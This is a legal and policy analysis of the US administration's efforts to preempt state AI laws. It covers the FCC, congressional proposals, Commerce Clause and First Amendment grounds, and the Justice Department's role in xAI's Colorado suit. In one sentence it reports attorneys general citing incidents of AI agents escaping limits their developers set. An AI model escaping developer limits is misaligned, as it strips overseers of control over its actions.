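In their weakest passage, for example, they warned that an FCC with power over everything involving AI could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. The FCC had asked about something much narrower. INCOMPAS, a trade group for network companies, wanted the agency to consider limits on AI that filters spam, routes calls or answers customers. If a state banned phone companies from using software to route calls, Section 253 might well apply. But that would not give the FCC authority to decide which safety tests OpenAI has to publish,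 which is the order's aim.

EPIC and two other advocacy groups told the agency much the same the next day. They argued that Congress had not given the FCC jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules and had repeatedly met opposition when it considered preempting them itself (EPIC 2026). The attorneys general asked the commission to "stand down" and let Congress decide first. Waiting for Congress is probably also the most realistic course for the administration. A disclosure standard would take the FCC months of notice and comment, and a state that enforces one of the affected laws would very likely sue as soon as the agency adopted the standard.

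### The March framework

Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and a statute that expressly overrides state AI laws would settle most of the disputes over the FTC and the FCC. On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that the order had requested. Their seven parts cover child protection, AI infrastructure, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce preparation and preemption, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

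The preemption part asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to create a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones". Read literally, it would leave in place a state law that imposes only a light burden. But a month earlier, the White House had called Utah's HB 286 unfixable, although it was mainly a disclosure bill. Officials who considered that bill too burdensome would presumably object to SB 53 as well.

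Section 8(b) of the order had already exempted state laws on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI from the preemption to be proposed to Congress. These exceptions do not cover Colorado's rules on hiring and lending or the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

Other parts of the framework would settle disputes in the industry's favor. The administration took the position that training a model on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It also asked Congress to prevent the federal government from coercing AI providers to change content for partisan or ideological reasons. That request is hard to reconcile with the FTC's proposal three months later, which would have federal investigators look for ideological aims in the design of AI products.

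Senator Marsha Blackburn had released her own proposal, a 291-page discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House released its version. Her draft would override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models and most state laws on digital replicas of people. In return, it would require AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm from high-risk systems and to publish records of the data they use. It would also let the federal government, the states and private individuals sue AI developers, and it would repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill by mid-April.

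Blackburn had led the effort to delete the state-law moratorium in 2025, so her draft supports the view that the 99–1 vote did not reject every kind of preemption. The draft also shows how much supporters of preemption disagreed. A company that lobbied for one national law to avoid 50 sets of state rules might well prefer the state rules to Blackburn's bill, because the bill, unlike SB 53, would let private individuals sue over harm from a model.

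### Child safety as part of a bargain

In June 2026 members of Congress discussed pairing preemption with federal rules on children's safety online. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes to pass preemption. They also had to win back members of their own party who thought that overriding state laws would leave children unprotected. Child safety has support in both parties, and a bill that included it would replace state laws with at least some federal rules.

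Such a bargain could fail over whether Congress writes the federal rule as a floor, which lets states be stricter, or as a ceiling, which does not. Companies that want one set of rules need a ceiling, but many state officials would accept only a floor, at least for children, because they doubt that Congress would update the law as quickly as states could.

The two halves of the bargain also cover different people. Federal limits on chatbots for teenagers would not help a Colorado job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejected, or require a frontier developer to report a dangerous incident. Legislators who cared about state protections in these areas would give them up for something unrelated. It is unclear what terms the negotiators considered on these points, or whether they agreed on any.

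Both sides had political funding. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor uniform federal rules, The Next Web reported. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards. The wider network around that group had pledged $50 million.

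### The states' appeal for federal regulation

On September 24, 2026, state attorneys general asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" for AI. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) gives the number of states as 23, but it lists 24 signatory states, including New York, as well as the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The attorneys general cited recent incidents in which AI agents escaped limits their developers had set, including reported incidents involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They warned that AI could soon threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security.

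The administration has long argued that AI needs national rules. The attorneys general also wanted national rules, but of nearly the opposite kind. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, international cooperation on the pace of AI development, and company leaders who could make decisions "unburdened by profit maximization". In its framework, the White House asks for a minimal burden on developers.

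They also did not offer to give up their own laws. They wrote that they were already "working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws" and needed federal help to prevent disasters. Twenty of the states had also signed the letter to the FCC nine months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a state can want federal safety rules and still object when an agency without clear authority strikes down the state's own laws. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general had separately written to Congress to oppose preemption, arguing that states need to protect people from scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbots.

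Their letter weakens one argument that states have used, that each legislature should decide how to test frontier AI. That position is harder to defend if frontier AI endangers national security, as they wrote. Congress could respond by regulating frontier models nationally and leaving the states in charge of hiring, lending and consumer protection. That division would probably get more support than a general override, although California, New York and Illinois would have to accept losing laws they had only just passed.

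In late November, EPIC still maintained that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it had contested every federal attempt to do so since the order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). On December 2, EPIC's Alan Butler debated federal preemption with Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had opposed (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

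It is unclear how close any preemption bill was to a vote at that point. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. The main duties under New York's RAISE Act begin two days earlier, on January 1.

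## The legal grounds for challenging a state AI law

Because Congress has passed no general AI statute, the federal government can defeat a state AI law in court only by showing that the law violates existing law. The order cites limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, and the First Amendment. The administration has relied most on the commerce argument, which the Supreme Court badly weakened in 2023. A First Amendment challenge is a greater threat to disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, but it is also the challenge that the federal government has the weakest claim to bring in its own name.

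### Discrimination against businesses from other states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this also limits what states can do, even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the Dormant Commerce Clause. David Sacks blurred the two ideas in December 2025 when he suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws because of its power over interstate commerce. That power belongs to Congress, which had not used it to override those laws. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time", according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

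The dormant Commerce Clause mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that if a law clearly discriminates against outsiders, the state must show that it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable neutral rule would work. States rarely meet this test, so an AI law that exempted developers headquartered in the state would probably fail.

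None of the main state AI laws openly discriminates against out-of-state companies. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, objected that the laws apply equally to companies inside and outside the state. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), an expert likewise said that the core of the administration's apparent argument requires discrimination.

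The Justice Department could answer that a neutral law can still discriminate in practice. Most leading American AI developers are in California, so the Illinois frontier law falls almost entirely on out-of-state companies. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations, and every producer was from another state. The Court upheld the law, partly because the business the producers lost could go to other out-of-state companies. Illinois has no large frontier developer, so its law could at most shift business between out-of-state companies.

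### Regulation beyond state borders

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Pork producers estimated that complying would raise farm production costs by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law did not discriminate but argued that it controlled farming in other states. A Justice Department lawyer was among those who argued on their side, but they lost 5–4.

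The case closely resembles the dispute over AI. A state with a very large market sets a condition on sales, and companies may find it cheaper to meet the condition everywhere than to make a separate product. Trump objected to this kind of effect when he complained in the order about state laws that reach beyond state borders.

All nine justices rejected the producers' proposed "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases the producers cited, on the prices of milk, liquor and beer, were about states trying to take away the advantages of out-of-state sellers. He added that the proposed rule would threaten many ordinary state laws, because almost every state law has some effect outside the state. The Justice Department therefore cannot win just by showing that a California rule changes the chatbot that people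 use in Ohio.

Challengers can still make a narrower argument, that a state may not directly regulate transactions wholly outside its borders. The Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which a plurality had objected to an Illinois law on corporate takeovers for that reason. A state other than Texas would run into the same problem if it fined a Texas company for selling an AI system to a Texas hospital.

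The law professors Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that whether a state law on online services violates the dormant Commerce Clause should depend partly on whether a company can reliably tell which state a user is in. A company that can tell is able to follow Colorado's rules in Colorado and ignore them elsewhere. That works well for a warning on a screen but less well for rules on training, because no developer could afford to train a separate frontier model for each state.

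Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) drew a similar distinction. It advised states to regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the development of models alone. It also warned that state laws could impose hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs and in effect set national standards. Following this advice would reduce a state's legal risk, but *Ross* shows that the Constitution does not always require it. The California law that survived in that case imposed a condition based on how farmers in other states raised their animals.

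### Undue burden and the *Pike* test

A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail if it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), a court upholds such a law unless its burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, the Supreme Court blocked an Arizona order that required a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, because the grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need.

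The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply this test to Proposition 12. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could, but agreed with Gorsuch and Thomas that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. The other four, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have sent the claim back to the lower court.

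The federal government's best hope is to win over both Roberts's group and Barrett. Barrett agreed with Roberts that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and wrote that she would have let them proceed if a court could have compared the costs with the benefits. Some benefits of AI laws are easier to measure than a moral objection to cruelty. For example, a court could estimate how much money applicants lose when they are wrongly refused loans, and compare this with the cost of testing the software.

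Roberts also distinguished the cost of complying with a rule from wider harm to a market. He stressed the producers' claim that the pork market was so interconnected that even farmers who did not sell in California would have to comply (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, 2023, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). A lawsuit against an AI law would therefore be stronger if it showed that developers had delayed or withheld products across the country, not just hired more compliance staff.

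The government might add that AI services resemble the trucks and trains that carry interstate trade, which courts have protected more closely than ordinary goods. It could also argue that differing state rules break up a national market. The law firm MBHB's *The Viability of Trump's AI Executive Order* sketched this argument but expected the task force to face an "uphill battle". The argument would be much more persuasive if state laws conflicted so that no single product could satisfy them all, as when one state requires an adjustment that another bans. *Ross* did not settle how courts should handle such a case. Different reporting deadlines do not create this conflict, because a company can meet the shortest one.

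Experts disagree about how much of the *Pike* test remains. The Congressional Research Service concluded that challengers will now have to allege discrimination before a court weighs burdens and benefits. That probably goes too far, since Sotomayor wrote that the Court "does not shut the door" on other claims. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation also argues that courts can strike down some nondiscriminatory laws. But the majority called for "extreme caution" and noted that the pork producers had repeatedly failed to get a national rule from Congress. Opponents of state AI laws have also repeatedly failed to get one.

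Even critics of state regulation recognize the difficulty of challenging these laws under the dormant Commerce Clause. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) described a "significant retreat" by the courts and urged Congress and the executive branch to act instead. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a different test, under which judges would ask whether a state law undermines what a union of states needs to function. The proposed test builds on a 1925 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis but is not a settled rule. Nine days before Trump signed the order, the law firm Arnold & Porter summarized the existing doctrine for an industry group in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

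### Which federal regulations could conflict

Congress has sometimes expressly replaced state rules with a national policy. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* cites the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act, which restricts state limits on emissions from new vehicles. The task force has no comparable statute for AI, so it has to look for conflicts between state AI laws and federal laws on other subjects.

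Existing federal statutes conflict with state AI laws only in narrow areas. The Airline Deregulation Act might protect an airline from a state rule on pricing algorithms. Federal law bars states from adding certain safety requirements to medical devices that have passed the strictest federal review, which could cover some diagnostic AI. National banks do not have to follow a state lending rule that significantly interferes with their powers. Section 230 overrides state laws that make websites liable for what other people post, but it is much less clear that it protects a company from liability for what its own chatbot writes.

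Any of these could defeat one application of a broad law, such as Colorado's original AI act, and leave the rest in force. None deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. The FTC's theory that altered outputs deceive customers does not apply to a requirement to publish safety information either.

The administration has also made preemption harder to argue by removing federal rules. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of very large models to report safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked that order, which the White House describes in Executive Order 14365 as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". If the federal reporting requirement were still in force, the Justice Department could at least argue that the reports California requires interfere with it.

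The government could reply that the decision not to regulate is itself federal policy. Courts sometimes accept this argument when Congress has put an agency in charge of a subject and the agency decides that nobody should regulate it. Congress has not clearly given any agency that authority over frontier AI.

A bolder argument would rest on foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy. The Justice Department could argue that state AI rules similarly weaken the country in its competition with China. But in *Garamendi* the president had made agreements with foreign governments about the insurance claims, which is much more specific than a general wish to stay ahead of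 China. The argument would also let a president override almost any state law that affected a strategic industry.

A federal statute would avoid these problems. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan pair of House members proposed barring states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The task force cannot rely on this text in court because it was a draft.

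### When a state can compel disclosure

Under the First Amendment, a company speaks when it publishes information about its products, so a state that requires it to publish that information is compelling speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that judges may apply.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
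|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Required factual statements in commercial speech | The statements are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

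The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose those costs. For years, courts usually treated laws requiring businesses to disclose facts the same way.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centers tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notices were not about the centers' own services and that abortion was a controversial topic. Companies have since used the decision to argue that a required statement can be controversial even if it is factual.

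The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has blocked a state law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks they posed to children, although those assessments were for the state rather than the public. But it upheld a local rule that required stores to warn customers about radiation from cell phones. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more comfortable with laws that make a company explain how its product works than with laws that make it call the product harmful.

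The early test case for AI is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He decided the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

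xAI told the Ninth Circuit that his decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's reply that the law covers "classic commercial speech". Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* took California's side, arguing that governments need substantial leeway to require useful facts about commercial products. So did a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). It is unclear whether the Ninth Circuit had decided the appeal by early December.

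On November 9 the same court ruled on two California climate laws, in a decision that matters for AI safety reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the state may require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The judges found it probably unconstitutional to make companies report indirect emissions from sources they do not control, or the financial risks they face from climate change. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the ruling a partial victory for the business groups that had sued.

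If federal lawyers used the First Amendment to challenge state requirements for safety reports, they would also weaken the administration's own plans, because the amendment binds the federal government too. A national disclosure standard from the FCC, or the disclosure rules in the House draft, could fail for the same reason as a state law.

### Whether the United States can sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy, and a cause of action, meaning a legal right to bring the claim. An AI company that must comply with a state law usually has both. It faces costs and fines, and Section 1983, a civil rights statute, lets it sue state officials who violate its constitutional rights, including those under the Dormant Commerce Clause. The federal government cannot sue under Section 1983 because the statute protects only citizens and other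 "persons", a term that does not include the federal government.

The federal government is in its strongest position when it claims preemption, because a state that enforces a law contrary to federal law injures the United States as a sovereign. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Justice Department sued over Arizona's immigration law and won on most of the disputed provisions. It did not need a statute specifically authorizing the suit. In a challenge to a state AI law, the difficulty would be finding a federal law that conflicts with it.

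To argue that a state AI law obstructs interstate commerce, the federal government can cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let it seek a court order against a railroad strike that was blocking trains and mail. But Congress had already legislated on railroads and the mail, whereas the Dormant Commerce Clause matters only where Congress has been silent. Courts have not settled whether the executive branch can sue to defend a power that belongs to Congress, after Congress has twice declined to use that power against state AI laws.

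The First Amendment claim is the hardest for the government to bring, because the right to stay silent belongs to the developers. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to let the Justice Department sue Philadelphia over police abuse of residents, because Congress had not authorized it to enforce other people's constitutional rights that way. Congress later authorized suits over police abuse, but it has not done the same for companies that object to compelled speech. Congress has also let the Attorney General join some equal protection cases, and the Justice Department made an equal protection claim against Colorado.

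The current Justice Department takes a broad view of its powers. In July 2026 it sued two states directly over gun rights, according to CBS News' *Justice Department sues Virginia, California over gun laws*. Those lawsuits don't show whether courts will accept that view.

The federal government can avoid much of the standing problem by supporting a company's lawsuit. It could intervene, joining the case as a party with its own claims, or file a statement of interest, which gives the court its view without making it a party. If it intervenes and asks for something different from what the company wants, it still needs its own standing. A statement of interest does not require standing, but it leaves the government without a claim if the company settles or drops its case.

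### Preliminary injunctions

A state law stays in force after someone sues over it, because a complaint contains only allegations. To stop enforcement before the case ends, the plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so that requirement is easier to meet with a First Amendment claim. But a state also suffers harm whenever a judge stops it from enforcing a law its legislature passed.

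xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's AI training data law, on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Bernal denied an injunction because the company had not shown that it was likely to succeed. The parties were still filing appeal briefs in July, and xAI had to comply with the law throughout.

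The climate case moved more slowly. Business groups sued in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the financial risk reporting requirement in November 2025, but the emissions rules stayed on schedule. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the first emissions reports were due on November 10, 2026, one day after the court ruled. A company that had stopped preparing because it expected the challenge to succeed would have missed the deadline.

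The choice of plaintiff also affects how many developers a ruling protects. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not grant an injunction broader than the plaintiff needs. If xAI won against California, the state could probably still enforce its law against other developers. A suit by the United States could protect all of them, because the federal government would claim an injury each time the state enforced the law against anyone. The industry therefore has a practical reason to want the Justice Department to sue.

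### SB 53 under each ground

California's frontier AI law is a useful test because Commerce has long seemed likely to list it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*.

A discrimination claim against SB 53 would almost certainly fail, because the law covers any developer above its thresholds, wherever the developer is based, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian.

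The law is more vulnerable to the claim that it regulates conduct outside California. The statutory text in the AGORA archive does not limit its duties to models that developers train or offer in the state. Read literally, it would cover a Texas company that released a frontier model only to Texans. A court would probably avoid this reading by assuming that legislators meant to regulate companies with some connection to California. The Justice Department would also struggle to find a real company that the literal reading would harm, since the leading developers all offer their models to Californians.

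Under *Pike*, the government could argue that a developer has only one safety process for the whole country. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so the state can in effect police that process everywhere. Rules in New York and Illinois add to the burden. California would answer that developers write their own frameworks and that the law cannot block a release. The legislature found that major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the extra burden is small. The benefits are uncertain, because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much the reports reduce the risk. But *Pike* requires a "clearly excessive" burden, and paperwork for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue is unlikely to meet that standard.

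The act leaves very little room for a preemption challenge. It lets a developer remove information from its published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the developer's contract with a federal agency. The government would have to rely on its foreign policy argument, and a court would probably want something more definite than the order's language about a race with adversaries.

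The First Amendment claim is much stronger against some parts of SB 53 than others. No court has ruled on these duties, so the last column of this table is this report's judgment based on the Ninth Circuit's decisions.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who sees the information | Closest comparison | Risk of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and languages | The public | Reports of a company's own emissions, which the court allowed | Low |
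| Report critical safety incidents | The state, under an exemption from public records law | Reports of a company's own emissions | Fairly low |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Existing content moderation policies, which the court suggested a state could require companies to disclose | Moderate |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public | Reports on climate risk and on risks to children, which the court blocked | High |

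The risk summaries are vulnerable because they require a company to assess how its product might contribute to mass death, which experts disagree about. A developer that thinks such fears are exaggerated would have to discuss them in terms California chose. The state could reply that the company picks its own methods, may conclude that the risk is low, and can use the technical report it already publishes with a model. But companies could also have stated their own views in the climate risk reports, and that did not save the requirement.

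Discussing the Illinois law, the law firm Akerman made a more favorable comparison, likening published safety frameworks to the disclosures that securities law requires, because the state does not decide which models or outputs are good. A court that accepted this comparison would probably treat the reports as commercial speech. Even under strict scrutiny, California could argue that preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest and that its law imposes the heaviest duties only on the largest developers.

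The Justice Department would still have to show that it could bring this claim without a developer as plaintiff. It would also have to explain the urgency, since SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December. If it persuaded a judge that the risk summaries were unconstitutional, the act's severability clause would keep the other duties in force, including publishing frameworks and reporting safety incidents.

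## The Justice Department's task force and the Colorado and Minnesota cases

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, one day before the order's deadline. Over the next eight months the department went to court over two state AI laws, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination and Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. Elon Musk's company xAI had already sued over both. The department joined the Colorado case as a party, but in Minnesota it only gave the court its views. It does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against a state over an AI law before September 2026, and no judge is known to have ruled on its arguments in either case.

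### Who sits on the task force

The Attorney General created the task force in a memo to all department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). The Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and the Associate Attorney General, the department's third-ranking official, is vice chair. The other members come from the offices of the Deputy and Associate Attorneys General, the Office of the Solicitor General (which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court) and the Civil Division. The Attorney General can add people from elsewhere in the department.

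The task force is therefore a committee of officials who already have other jobs. The memo does not mention a budget or name any state law as a target. It repeats the order's instruction that the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy, and it gives the same legal grounds for those challenges.

Task force members must consult four presidential advisers "from time to time" about which state laws to challenge: the advisers on AI and crypto, on science and technology, and on economic policy, and the White House counsel. The White House can therefore suggest targets, but the department's lawyers have to find a legal claim and sign the filings.

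In November 2026 the department announced a separate AI task force. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the new group would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026. Senate Bill 24-205, the state's broad act on high-risk AI systems, was due to apply from June 30. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (xAI, 2026), the company called AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression", and it asked the court to stop Colorado from enforcing the act against it.

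Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the company's six claims under four parts of the Constitution. The company argued under the First Amendment that Colorado would make it change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on fairness, by "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". It also objected to the act's disclosure duties as compelled speech. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that it would have to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth".

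xAI argued that the act violated the dormant Commerce Clause because it reached any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and because retraining a model for the whole country would cost far more than the act's speculative benefits in one state could justify. It also argued that terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk" were too vague for a company to know what to do, and that the act's exception for some efforts to increase diversity violated equal protection.

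The free speech claim relied on a broad reading of the act. The act's main duties applied to Grok only if someone used it as a substantial factor in a decision such as hiring or lending, so asking it about the history of racism would not have triggered them. But xAI sells access to Grok as a general-purpose model. If a bank built a lending tool on it, xAI might have had to adjust the model, which could have changed its answers on other subjects too. The court never reached the technical question of how much of Grok the act would have affected.

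### The equal protection argument

On April 24 the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side. Weiser did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Domenico relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. That law gives the federal government an unconditional right to intervene in an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance, which the acting Attorney General had done.

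The department made only equal protection claims. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's complaint did not mention any effects on interstate commerce, the first ground the order suggests. The Civil Rights Act probably explains the choice. It gave the department a secure basis for joining the case on equal protection grounds, whereas a commerce claim would have led to a dispute over whether the federal government could bring one.

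The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Courts are very suspicious of state rules that treat people differently by race, and they also look closely at rules based on sex. The department argued that Colorado was forcing private companies to do what the state could not do itself. It reasoned that the act makes companies guard against differences in how their systems affect protected groups, and that almost any system will produce some differences. A company that fears liability will therefore adjust its system until the groups' results match, and the department wrote that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In hiring or admissions, where places are limited, the department's reasoning was that giving a place to someone in one group means denying it to someone in another.

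Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the employer's model picks 50 men and 30 women to interview. If the employer raises every woman's score until the model picks 40 of each, ten men lose an interview because of their sex. The department says Colorado's act encourages this result. But the employer might instead find that the model marks applicants down for career breaks, which don't predict who does the job well. Removing that factor for everyone could narrow the gap without scoring anyone by sex.

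The Supreme Court has treated these two responses differently. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), it allowed housing claims based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent. It encouraged race-neutral remedies and warned that racial quotas would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled that New Haven violated a statute by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, but it left the constitutional question open. In 2023 it ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The department could cite all three decisions, but none struck down a law against disparate impact.

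The department's case depends largely on whether Colorado's act left companies no choice but to adjust their results by demographic group. The department said the act imposed liability based on "statistics alone". Colorado could have answered that the act covered only "unlawful" differences. In federal employment law, a statistical gap starts the inquiry, and an employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. The department's best reply is that the act made companies correct their systems "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". A company that cannot predict which gaps a court would allow may decide to remove them all.

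The Justice Department also attacked the exception for diversity, which its press release called an "explicit carveout for discriminatory algorithms". The wording that Barnes & Thornburg quote is narrower. It exempts companies that use AI to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants to promote diversity or make up for past discrimination. An employer that used AI to advertise a job to more women would widen the pool without stopping any man from applying. The exception also did not override federal law, so a company that rejected men because of their sex could still face a federal discrimination claim.

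Even so, Colorado's statute favored one set of motives, and since the 2023 admissions ruling courts have been skeptical of diversity as a reason for treating races differently. This claim may have been the easier one to win. Winning might have disappointed xAI, though, because a judge could have struck down only the exception, and the rest of the act would then have counted more conduct as discrimination than before.

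The argument could affect laws well beyond AI. Barnes & Thornburg thought it might limit the power of states and even federal agencies to require demographic balancing. But the argument would not help the administration against California's SB 53 or the other frontier AI laws, which require safety disclosures and do not regulate differences between groups.

### Colorado pauses the act and replaces it

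Weiser never filed an answer defending the act. His office declined to comment on the intervention, and on the same day he and xAI asked the court to suspend the case. Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) reported that he had agreed not to enforce the act while the state finished writing rules for it and legislators considered replacing it.

On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a version of the agreement, which the Justice Department had also joined. His order bars Weiser from opening an investigation or taking any other enforcement step over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The order also covers any law that replaced or amended the act during the 2026 legislative session.

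These terms probably gave the industry more than xAI would have won from a judge. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the order as protecting "alleged violations" from penalties and investigation, and the order's text does not limit that protection to xAI. After *Trump v. CASA*, an injunction that xAI won over the state's objection would usually have covered only xAI. Chung approved the pause because it would save the parties money and harm nobody else, without finding that the act was unconstitutional or that xAI was likely to win.

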